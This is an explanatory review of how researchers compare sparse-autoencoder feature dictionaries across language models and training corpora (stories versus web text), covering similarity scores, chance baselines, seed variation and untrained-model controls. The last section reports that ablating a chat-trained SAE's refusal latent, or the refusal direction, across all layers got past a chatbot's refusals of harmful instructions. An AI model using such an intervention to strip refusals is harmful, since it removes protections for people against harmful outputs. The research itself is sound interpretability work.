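Suppose the distances among three tokens are 1, 3 and 3.5 in one model and 2, 5 and 6 in the other, listed in the same order. The ranks agree, so RSA is 1. RSA depends only on how the distances rank, not on their exact values or the tokens' coordinates.

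None of these measures identifies which features the models share. Two models could score highly because they share features for common English patterns, even if only one had any feature for HTML.

### Pairing latents and then comparing their geometry

Lan, Torr and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Each row in their tables represents a latent instead of a token and contains that latent's decoder direction. Latents have no fixed order, so the procedure must first match the rows of one table to those of the other.

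Lan and colleagues ran about 30,000 tokens of OpenWebText through Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and paired each latent in one model's dictionary with its most highly correlated latent in the other's. They filtered the pairs, arranged the remaining decoder directions in matching order and computed SVCCA and RSA scores. They then shuffled the pairing at random, usually 100 times, and recomputed the scores. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores reach the real one, the similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

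The pairing uses activations and the scores use decoder weights, so good pairs don't guarantee a high score. In some cases the paired latents had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03. A high score means that latents that fire together also have similar relations to the other latents in their own models. For example, the latents for two month names lie close together in both models.

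The filters remove most of the latents. They keep a pair only if the five tokens that most activate each latent include at least one word in common. They also remove a pair if either latent has a newline, a space, a punctuation mark or a padding token among its top five, if the pair's correlation is below 0.1, or if several latents share the same partner. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 8,170 of 32,768 latents remained before the filter for shared partners and 4,796 (about 15%) after it.

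Filtering can raise a score without any change in the models. If four of ten pairs agree at 0.9 and six at 0.1, the average is 0.42. Removing five of the low-scoring pairs raises it to 0.74. Lan and colleagues saw a similar rise when they compared two SAEs for the same TinyStories model. Removing latents for periods and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the rise didn't come simply from having fewer latents.

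They removed punctuation because a model can collect information about a whole phrase at its last token. One latent may fire on the exclamation mark in "I am BOB!" because of the name, and another on the mark in "that cat ate!" because of the food. If the sample contains few other names or foods, the two latents can look alike although they represent different things. Such pairs are probably mistakes, so it makes sense to drop them.

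This filter has a serious drawback for stories and web text, though. The end of a sentence is one of the features both kinds of model are most likely to share, but the filter would discard its latent because periods would be among the top tokens. The final score also describes only the pairs that remain after filtering. Shuffling those pairs tests whether the pairing among them matters, but even if the probability of getting the score by chance is low, the two dictionaries could still be mostly different.

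For groups of latents on one topic, such as emotions, Lan and colleagues added a second test that compares them with randomly chosen sets of latents of the same size. This checks whether any two sets of that size would score as highly.

### What unrelated features score

Picking the best match from many candidates produces a positive score by chance, so the baseline should usually be above zero. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The highest of 4,096 such values is typically about 0.16, or 3.6 standard deviations above zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Universality* reports a similar baseline for the mean maximum cosine similarity of Pythia SAEs, about 0.15 and always below 0.20.

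The same study's baseline for correlations is about 0.40. Its baselines come from SAEs for two different layers as well as from random weights. Layers of one model share some features, so a comparison between layers can include real agreement. Wang and colleagues instead used a random SAE with as many latents as the real one and the same number active per token. Its average best correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.45 would thus be hardly better than chance in the first study but well above it in the second. A comparison of a story-trained and a web-trained model needs a baseline from its own dictionaries and text.

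CKA has a similar problem, and it gets worse with the width of the models. Suppose both tables contain unrelated random numbers that vary equally in every direction. With d₁ and d₂ columns and n rows, the expected score is roughly

√( d₁d₂ / ((n + d₁)(n + d₂)) )

With 1,000 tokens, two unrelated models that are each 256 dimensions wide would score about 0.20. If the second model were 1,600 dimensions wide, the score would be about 0.35. A small story-trained model could therefore seem more similar to a large web-trained model than to a small one, only because the large one has more dimensions. With 100,000 tokens, both scores would be below 0.01.

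Depth adds to the bias because researchers often compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Comparing a five-layer model with a 12-layer model gives 60 pairs, while comparing it with a 48-layer model gives 240 and so more chances of a high score. In simulations with unrelated random layers, Gröger and colleagues found clearly higher maximum CKA scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

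Their remedy is to shuffle the rows of one table many times and recompute the score each time. They combine the real score with the shuffled ones, and take as the threshold τ the value that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is

calibrated = max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

With τ = 0.4, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and anything up to 0.4 becomes 0. A researcher who reports the highest score over all layers has to repeat that search for each shuffle. By the same principle, a stricter test for Lan and colleagues' procedure would also repeat the pairing and filtering for each shuffle.

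Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration method to 204 pairs of language and vision models. Earlier work had found that better language models resemble vision models more closely. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. Another measure of similarity is the share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that are the same in both models, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. With n items, the chance level for this measure is 10/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for the study's 1,024 items, and it doesn't depend on the models' width.

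*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the drop for CKA may come from the calibration itself. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension (roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially), which differs between layers. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.5 with a chance level of 0.1, and another scores 0.45 purely by chance. The highest score is 0.5, but shuffling gives a threshold of about 0.45, so the calibrated score is only 0.09. If the first pair were calibrated alone, it would score 0.44. A debiased version of CKA avoids this problem because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. When two models have very different layers, it therefore seems safer to correct each pair before looking for the highest score.

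### Rare features, mixed text and different tokenizers

The matching rate depends heavily on whether latents that never fire on the comparison text count as unmatched. Suppose 300 of 1,000 latents never fire and 420 of the others have a match. The matching rate is 42% of all latents, or 60% of the 700 that fire. The second figure is fairer to the models, but it leaves out the features most likely to depend on web text.

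Latents that fire only a few times are also a problem. If two latents each fire on only one token in the sample, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. In *Sparse Autoencoder Universality*, latents most commonly fired about once in 100 tokens, which would give about 300 firings in a sample of 30,000 tokens. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire about three times. It helps to require a minimum number of firings, or to use a longer text, as Wang and colleagues did.

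Mixing stories and web pages gives more latents a chance to fire, but it can also create correlations. Suppose two latents each fire independently on a random half of all story tokens and never on web pages. Their correlation is zero within the stories but 0.33 on an even mixture, because neither fires on web pages. The effect is weaker for latents that fire rarely. If each fires on a tenth of the story tokens, the correlation on the mixture is only 0.05. Researchers can avoid this effect by computing correlations separately for stories and for web pages. Shuffled baselines should also take the type of text into account. Gröger and colleagues note that their guarantees require interchangeable rows, and that shuffles of grouped data should respect the groups. Here that means at least shuffling story tokens only with story tokens, and probably moving whole passages together, since neighboring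 tokens are related.

Correlating activations token by token also requires both models to split the text in the same places. For this reason, Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. SimpleStories models and GPT-2 use different tokenizers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe an algorithm for aligning tokens in such cases. It goes through both token sequences and extends the shorter piece of text until the two pieces match. If one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", the algorithm adds "9" to "198" to match "1989". For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it aligned 992 of 1,000 text samples.

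Ognev and colleagues extended this algorithm to more than two models and took each model's activation at the last token of the matching piece. A latent that fires on "198" but not on the final "9" would then seem silent. This would probably happen often with a SimpleStories model, because its vocabulary of 4,096 tokens must split many words on a web page into fragments. The high success rate for two large web-trained models shows that the pieces of text can be matched, but not that the last-token activations contain everything a small story-trained model represents.

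Small models often have small dictionaries, which limits how much of a larger dictionary can be matched. If a story-trained model's dictionary has 4,096 latents and a web-trained model's has 32,768, one-to-one matching can pair at most 12.5% of the larger dictionary, even when it pairs 100% of the smaller one. A matching rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states which dictionary it refers to and how large the other one is.

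## How much dictionaries differ when the text stays the same

Training an SAE twice on the same activations gives two different dictionaries, because each run starts from different random weights and can reach a different solution. Any comparison between a story-trained and a web-trained model includes this disagreement. Suppose 30% of the latents in a web-trained model's dictionary have a match in a story-trained model's dictionary. If two dictionaries for the web-trained model match each other at 90%, the training text is one possible cause of the drop to 30%. If they also match at only 30%, the comparison gives no evidence that the text made a difference. The studies below don't compare story-trained models with web-trained ones, but they show how large a difference has to be before the text could explain it.

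### Seed tests on a story model and a web model

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the one-layer model TinyStories-1L-21M, changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, and was trained on about 123 million tokens of TinyStories. The two SAEs' directions are comparable because both were trained on the same model. Lan and colleagues matched each latent to the closest one in the other SAE. The average cosine similarity was 0.9, and no two latents had the same match. Random directions in a space of this size would average about 0.12.

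The average also limits how many latents can have a poor match. If a share p of them scored below 0.7, the average would be below 1 − 0.3p even if all the others scored a perfect 1. With an average of 0.9, p must be less than a third, so more than two thirds of the latents had a partner at 0.7 or above. Paulo and Belrose use the same threshold but also require the encoder directions to agree.

In this test, removing the latents for periods and padding raised the SVCCA score from 0.73 to 0.94. Pairing in the other direction gave 0.80 before filtering and 0.94 after it, with 13,073 pairs remaining. Random pairs scored about 0.004. Latents for periods and padding therefore seem to agree less well than the rest, even between two dictionaries for the same model. If a period latent in a story-trained model had only a loose counterpart in GPT-2, that alone would be weak evidence that the training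 text caused the difference.

Lan and colleagues ran a similar test on the web-trained Pythia-70m and found much lower agreement. Two SAEs for the same layer had an average SVCCA score of 0.376, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores 1. Agreement was high in the first layer and very low in some later ones.

We can't conclude that training on stories makes features more reproducible, because the two tests differ in too many other ways. The TinyStories model has one layer and Pythia-70m has six. The Pythia SAEs had 32,768 latents, or 64 for each dimension of the activations, compared with 16 in the TinyStories test. They also used a Top-K rule instead of an L1 penalty, and the filter for Pythia removed many more kinds of latent.

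The 123 million tokens used to train SAEs on TinyStories are about a quarter of that dataset, which often repeats the same words and situations. The Pythia SAEs trained on a similar number of tokens, 100 million from RedPajama, but these were a tiny sample of a much more varied corpus and probably included only a few examples of many features. Lan and colleagues attribute the poor quality of these SAEs to the small number of training tokens. When they compared different layers of Pythia-70m using SAEs trained on 8.2 billion tokens, the middle and later layers were noticeably similar. With the 100-million-token SAEs, some of those layers showed almost no similarity. A fairer test would train SAEs with identical settings on a one-layer story model and a one-layer web model.

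### Dictionary size and type of SAE

Paulo and Belrose give the best-known figures for web-trained models. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens of The Pile in the same order each time. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30%.

On Pythia-160m, dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or allowed more latents to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than Top-K SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents in both of the dictionaries they compared. The TinyStories SAEs also had an L1 penalty and fairly small dictionaries, so their high overlap is unsurprising whatever text the model was trained on.

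Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same Pythia layer. About 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 58% chance of being absent from each of the other eight, only about 1% would be absent from all of them (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some latents are much less reproducible than others. Latents that fire rarely were the most likely to have no counterpart, but some that fire often had none either.

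One of the unmatched latents responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model's description of it was accurate enough to identify 86.5% of test examples correctly. But the latent's assigned partner in another dictionary had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A latent for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" had a partner with an alignment of 0.97 and almost the same description.

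The citation latent is in the first dictionary for the web-trained model but missing from a second dictionary for the same model. It would almost certainly also be missing from a dictionary for a story-trained model. The difference in training text would probably be the reason, since children's stories don't cite court cases. But the missing match wouldn't be evidence of this, because the latent can go missing even when the text stays the same.

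### The effect of the SAE's training budget

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how much activation data an SAE needs by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from FineWeb text and matching each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million. It counted shared latents by the same rule and threshold as Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK is a variant of Top-K that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

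| Model | SAE type | Shared at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | L1 penalty | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 penalty | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160m | L1 penalty | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Agreement rose with the budget in every row, and the L1 SAEs agreed more with their reference at every budget. An SAE can reproduce activations well even when its dictionary hardly matches the reference. The BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference on a scale where 1 means that replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged.

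Each of these figures compares an SAE trained on a small budget with one trained on a large budget, so none is a seed baseline. The table has no row for two 500-million-token SAEs with different seeds, which would show the highest agreement one could expect. The SAEs also probably started from the same random weights, because two of the three matched pairs that the paper lists as examples occupy the same position in both dictionaries (latents 2782 and 1507). With independent starting weights, the chance of each such match would be at most 1 in 16,384. If the SAEs did share their starting weights, changing the seed as well would probably lower the agreement further.

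Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains much of the agreement another group found between dictionaries for neighboring layers. A comparison of a story-trained with a web-trained model should therefore use different seeds for its baseline. It should also give all its SAEs the same amount of training, because a well-trained public dictionary for Pythia and a quickly trained one for a TinyStories model could otherwise differ mainly because of the unequal training.

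### Different directions in the same space

More data may not be enough to make two dictionaries agree. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data will converge to the same features, but only under certain conditions, including that all the best solutions contain the same directions, though possibly in a different order, and that training finds one of these solutions.

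The best solution isn't always unique. Suppose some activations are spread evenly over a plane. One SAE could cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that any point is a sum of positive amounts of two of them. Another could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees and work equally well. Both dictionaries describe the same plane, but their closest directions are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none pass a threshold of 0.7.

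There is some evidence that this happens in real SAEs. According to the summary in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that latents which change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across seeds. This helps explain how Lan and colleagues could find similar spaces while Paulo and Belrose found that most individual latents differed. It also means that a low matching rate between a story-trained and a web-trained model wouldn't prove that the models represent different things.

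Researchers have also tried to make SAEs more stable. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the fact that each latent has two directions, an encoder direction e that detects it and a decoder direction d that writes it back. Ordinary training lets these drift apart. If a single latent has to reconstruct an activation x perfectly, without biases, then

x = (e · x) d

This makes x a multiple of d, say αd. Substituting αd for x gives αd = α(e · d)d, so e · d must equal 1. In ordinary SAEs, e · d is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others. Latents with a low e · d tend to be harder to find in a second dictionary.

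Aligned training keeps the product at 1 for every latent by computing e from a freely trained vector a:

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) d

For example, if d is (1, 0) and a is (0.4, 0.5), then e is (1, 0.5), and e · d is 1. Two aligned SAEs with different seeds agreed more than two ordinary ones throughout training in a test on Gemma 2 2B with 65,000 latents and a Top-K rule. Brzozowski and Chung plot the average best cosine similarity and don't count shared latents, so their result isn't comparable with the 30% for Llama. Aligned training also leaves almost no dead latents (those that never fire). Dead latents receive little or no training signal and are unlikely to match, so part of the gain may come from having fewer of them.

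Greater stability doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found better features. Brzozowski and Chung report that another method, archetypal SAEs, appeared stable because its runs shared their starting points. A stable SAE would still be useful for comparing training corpora, because smaller effects of the text can be detected when results vary less between seeds.

### Changing the language model's seed as well

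All the tests so far compare dictionaries for a single language model. Story-trained and web-trained models are trained separately, so a baseline for comparing them should also include the differences that arise when the same model is trained twice. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers on the same text from different seeds, fitted an SAE to each, and paired latents by the correlation of their activations. According to Lan and colleagues, the SAEs had correlated latents that fired on the same concepts in both models.

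This is close to the baseline needed for a matched comparison of stories and web text, where the only further change would be the text. The agreement is also encouraging, given that at most about 4% of neurons recurred across seeds in the GPT-2 study. Separate models can evidently learn similar latents even when most of their neurons have no counterpart. However, a result for one-layer models may not hold for deeper ones, and the study used only broad text. Agreement between seeds could also differ between stories and web text, so a full baseline would need at least two models trained on each.

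### Untrained models as a control

Two models can also appear to share features that neither of them learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia models across a wide range of sizes, with weights randomised in several ways. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for trained models on reconstruction and on how accurately a language model could describe their latents. Heap and colleagues concluded that such scores are useful but insufficient, and recommended random models as a routine control, along with measures of how abstract a feature is.

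An SAE can find readable latents even in an untrained transformer, because the transformer still assigns each token its own vector, and each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there. For example, the activation at every period contains the same period vector, plus some noise from the context. The SAE can learn that vector's direction, giving a latent that fires on periods. Lan and colleagues note that the readable latents of random models tend to be this simple, often responding to a single token.

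If two untrained models each had a latent for periods, the two latents would fire on the same tokens and their activations would be highly correlated. So when latents respond to a single token, a match between their activations is weak evidence of learning.

Lan and colleagues checked whether this could explain their own results. They trained SAEs on the original Pythia-70m and on a version with random weights in every layer except the token embeddings. The SAEs captured 63 to 80% of the variation in the random model's activations and 70 to 82% in the trained model's. But when the researchers paired latents across the two models, only about 1% of the pairs passed their filters, and the SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, even between matching layers. They concluded that the similarity they had found between trained models reflects what the models learned to compute, and not only the statistics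 of the text.

This is good evidence that the relations between features in a trained model aren't already present in a random one, especially since both versions had the same trained embeddings. But the 1% figure is less striking than it looks, because only 2 to 4% of pairs passed even when both SAEs came from trained models and had this small training budget. The filters also removed latents for punctuation, so the test can't show whether a latent for periods depends on training.

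In a related control, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed either the directions of the SAE's latents or their activation patterns to random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The study also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four common designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation. If SAEs for language models miss as much, a feature could be absent from a dictionary even though the model represents it.

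In a comparison of a story-trained and a web-trained model, these controls matter most for simple features. If both dictionaries had a latent that fires on every period, the match might only reflect that both models receive periods as input. A latent that fires on periods that end sentences, but not on those in "3.14" or a file name, would be better evidence of a shared learned feature because it has to use the context. Even then, the untrained versions of both models should be checked for the same latent, since random attention layers can pass along some information about neighboring tokens.

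## One model, with dictionaries trained on stories and on web text

Researchers can isolate the effect of a dictionary's training text by training SAEs on one language model's activations for different corpora. Seonglae Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, did this with GPT-2 small, using TinyStories and three corpora made wholly or partly of web pages. Because GPT-2 was trained only on web text, the experiment shows which features can be extracted from a web-trained model by training an SAE on stories, but not which features a story-trained model learns.

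### Matching rates across corpora

Cho trained 73 SAEs. The baseline SAE was trained on OpenWebText, using layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers. It has 12,288 latents, or 16 for each dimension of the residual stream, and a Top-K rule keeps 16 of them active on each token. All the SAEs describe the same model, so Cho could compare their decoder directions by cosine similarity. A latent counted as matched if its closest counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 12,288 random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.14, so chance can't explain even the lowest match rate in the table.

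| Text used to train the two SAEs | Matching rate | Relative to the OpenWebText seed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TinyStories for both, different seeds | 55.65% | 101% |
| OpenWebText for both, different seeds | 54.85% | 100% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29.48% | 54% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.56% | 43% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.45% | 28% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11.48% | 21% |
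| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.21% | 11% |

About 6,700 of the 12,288 latents have a match when only the seed changes, compared with about 1,900 when TinyStories replaces OpenWebText. SAEs trained on stories are about as reproducible across seeds as SAEs trained on web text, so the low match rates between stories and web text are an effect of the text and not just of noisier training on stories.

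Dictionaries trained on different web corpora also differ a good deal. The two comparisons between web corpora average 26.5%, while the three with TinyStories average 11%. Nearly two thirds of the total fall from 54.85% to 11% occurs between one web corpus and another, and moving from web text to stories accounts for the rest. Cho left out the comparison of OpenWebText with the Pile because the Pile contains OpenWebText, but it would have been useful for showing how high the rate goes when two corpora overlap.

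Cho trained only one SAE each on the Pile and RedPajama, so this study has no seed baseline for either corpus. *FaithfulSAE*, a later study by Cho and five colleagues, compared seeds on the Pile and FineWeb. It used dictionaries of the same size for the same layer of GPT-2, but with 48 active latents per token instead of 16, and matched latents one-to-one. Two seeds agreed on 54.05% of latents for the Pile and 52.09% for FineWeb, so the Pile's baseline is probably close to OpenWebText's. The similarity between the two studies' figures also suggests that Cho's simpler rule, which lets several latents share a partner, didn't inflate the seed baselines much.

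The SAEs compared on the Pile and RedPajama also started from the same seed, and so from the same weights. Shared starting weights tend to raise agreement, so changing the text may have a larger effect than the table indicates. Some latents may have received almost no training in either run. These would still be close to their shared starting directions and could count as matches without representing anything.

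The dictionaries were also still changing when training stopped. Cho found that only about 70% of latents matched between an SAE trained on 100 million tokens and one trained on 400 million, although the loss had barely changed. Matching on encoder directions consistently gave lower rates than matching on decoder directions. The exact percentages therefore depend on training length and matching method, which have nothing to do with stories, so the order of the rows is more informative than any single figure.

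Even so, the figures are low enough that a low matching rate between published dictionaries trained on different text wouldn't show that the models had learned different features.

### SAE type and sparsity

Cho concluded that the dataset influences a dictionary more than does the seed, the type of SAE or the number of active latents. The next table gives the matching rates when the text stays the same and one of these settings changes. JumpReLU is a type of SAE that sets a latent to zero unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold.

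| Difference between the two SAEs | Both trained on OpenWebText | Both trained on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K and BatchTopK | 53.94% | 42.80% |
| Top-K and JumpReLU | 56.56% | 42.80% |
| JumpReLU and BatchTopK | 60.20% | 45.36% |
| 16 and 32 active latents | 54.95% | 49.60% |
| 32 and 64 active latents | 55.51% | 42.96% |
| 16 and 64 active latents | 42.83% | 33.06% |

Every rate here is higher than every rate between corpora, which supports Cho's conclusion. But going from 16 to 64 active latents on TinyStories gives 33.06%, not far above the 29.48% for the Pile and RedPajama. Most of these figures come from a single run, so it isn't certain that changing the web corpus matters more than a large change in sparsity. The evidence that switching between stories and web text matters more is much stronger, since the highest rate between stories and a web corpus is less than half of 33.06%.

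The figure 42.80% appears twice in the table, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Cho's list of trained SAEs includes JumpReLU dictionaries only for TinyStories, so it's unclear where the table's two JumpReLU figures for OpenWebText come from.

In all six rows, dictionaries trained on TinyStories agree less than those trained on OpenWebText. Cho found this surprising because the stories are less varied. One possible explanation is that 12,288 latents are more than the stories need. An SAE with spare latents can split a common feature into many narrow ones, such as separate latents for "said" after different characters' names. There are many ways to split a feature, so a different setting could easily lead to a different split. However, this wouldn't explain why the seed baseline is no lower for TinyStories.

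### Dictionary size

Cho also compared dictionaries with 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. On OpenWebText, 89.22% of the latents in the smallest dictionary had a match in the largest, but only 25.56% of those in the largest had a match in the smallest. The MIT study of Pythia SAEs found the same asymmetry.

Some latents in the largest dictionary must share a partner in the smallest. About 3,141 latents in the largest dictionary (25.56%) have a match in the smallest, while about 2,741 in the smallest (89.22%) have a match in the largest. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so any latent that serves as a partner must itself have a match. At least 400 of the larger dictionary's matches therefore reuse a partner that another latent already has. In these cases, the larger dictionary may have split one feature into several.

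Other latents in a large dictionary are new. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, and finds that 657 latents in the larger one have no counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine similarity above 0.7. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart responds to words like "suggest" and "report", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.352.

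Seed agreement falls as dictionaries grow. On OpenWebText it was 83.46% for 3,072 latents, 65.90% for 6,144 and 54.85% for 12,288. On TinyStories it was 71.37%, 71.37% and 55.65%, though the repeated value may be another copying error. Cho had expected agreement to rise, on the theory that a large enough dictionary would approach one ideal set of features. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell with dictionary size on Pythia-160m.

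All comparisons with the Pile and RedPajama used the largest dictionary size. Smaller dictionaries might agree better across corpora, because an SAE with few latents must use them for common patterns, many of which appear in both stories and web text. Comparing dictionaries of several sizes would show whether the features that depend on the text are mostly the rarer ones.

### Reconstruction on other corpora

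Two dictionaries could have few latents in common and still capture the same information. A commenter on Cho's study suggested testing this by measuring how well each dictionary reconstructs activations from the other corpora. The usual score is explained variance,

EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

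Cho ran 10,000 sequences from each corpus through the SAEs. Those trained on web corpora worked fairly well on each other's text, although the squared error and the damage to GPT-2's predictions were two to three times as high as on their own text. Those trained on TinyStories performed poorly on the other corpora, which Cho attributed to the synthetic nature of the stories. Cho still concluded that explained variance was close enough to 1 to show that the combination of learned features stays consistent across datasets, even where individual latents don't match.

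Results from web corpora give this conclusion some support. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho and colleagues reconstructed GPT-2's activations with different SAEs and trained simple classifiers on the results. The choice of web corpus made little difference to the classifiers' accuracy. They were 77.2% accurate at judging the sentiment of film reviews with the SAE trained on FineWeb and 75.0% with the one trained on the Pile. The corresponding figures were 69.9% and 69.1% for judging whether sentences were grammatical, and 65.0% and 64.4% for judging Yelp reviews. The study doesn't report the same test for an SAE trained on TinyStories, so its results don't show whether the conclusion extends to stories.

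High explained variance is also weak evidence about features. In the earlier example, two dictionaries cover the same plane equally well, one with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other with directions at 60, 180 and 300. If the direction at 0 degrees represents the end of a sentence, only the first dictionary has a latent for it. The second needs its latents at 60 and 300 degrees to fire together to represent it, and each of those also fires for another feature.

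In this example the combinations are consistent, as Cho suggests, since each direction in one dictionary is a fixed sum of two in the other. We can't tell from explained variance whether this is also true of GPT-2. We would need to show that each unmatched latent corresponds to a small, stable group of latents in the other dictionary.

Explained variance can also hide the loss of a rare feature. Suppose HTML tags make up 1% of the tokens in a sample and vary as much as other tokens do. An SAE that captures 95% of the variance elsewhere but only 20% on the tags would score

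0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.9425

instead of 0.95. It would have lost most of the information specific to HTML, and the overall score would hardly show it. A large increase in error can look harmless for a similar reason. If an SAE explains 95% of the variance on its own corpus, tripling its error on another corpus still leaves 85%.

The weak results for TinyStories count against Cho's conclusion more directly. If the same combinations of features were available in every dictionary, the TinyStories SAEs should have reconstructed web text about as well as the others did. Their worse reconstruction suggests that they lack some of the directions needed to reconstruct web text, but it doesn't show which ones. Part of the error could also come from latents whose directions would work on web text but whose thresholds or strengths are suited to stories.

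*Stitching SAEs of different sizes* uses a more specific test that could settle much of this. For a latent with no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, it compares each SAE's squared error on examples where the latent fires and where it doesn't. When the "make sure" latent was active, error rose by 0.293 for the larger SAE and 0.589 for the smaller one. The average over all 657 unmatched latents showed a similar pattern, so the smaller dictionary was missing information that those latents carried. The same test would work for dictionaries trained on different corpora. Suppose a latent from the OpenWebText dictionary has no match in the TinyStories dictionary. If the TinyStories SAE's error jumps where that latent fires, the TinyStories dictionary is missing the information. If the error is no worse than usual, the information is probably there in other directions.

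### A concept that web text leaves out

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how changing the dictionary's training corpus affects one important concept. Their study doesn't include stories, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well overall and still miss a concept. They trained two SAEs on activations from the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model. One used text from the Pile, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, the same settings and 400 million training tokens.

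| Dictionary corpus | Test text | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 |
| The Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 |
| Chats | The Pile | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 |

Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, but its unexplained variance was only about a third higher on the other kind. That is less than the two- to threefold increase in error between Cho's web corpora. By that standard, the two dictionaries seem fairly interchangeable.

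Kissane and colleagues then tested how well each SAE could reconstruct the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had identified. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones, and removing it makes a chatbot comply with requests it would normally refuse. Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of instructions. The chat SAE's reconstruction was much closer to the original than the Pile SAE's. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

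The latents also differ in meaning. The chat dictionary's most important latent for the direction fires at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. The Pile dictionary's closest single latent fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seems to represent mentions of harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile has plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions, so an SAE trained on it gains little from a separate latent for them.

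An intervention confirmed that the difference matters to the model's behavior. For a latent with a direction d of length 1, they replaced every activation x, in every layer, with

x′ = x − (x · d) d

which removes the part of x that lies along d. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat SAE's latent got past the model's refusals more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's latent did, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The chat latent therefore reflects something the model uses, and isn't merely a pattern in the chat text.

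This shows that high explained variance does not guarantee consistent features. The model was the same throughout and the Pile SAE reconstructed chats reasonably well, but the SAE had no good latent for a concept that controls whether the model answers. Similarly, a dictionary trained on OpenWebText could have one latent for moral advice in general, while a dictionary trained on stories has one for the lesson at the end of a story. If so, a researcher who looked only at the OpenWebText dictionary would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 has no feature for such lessons.

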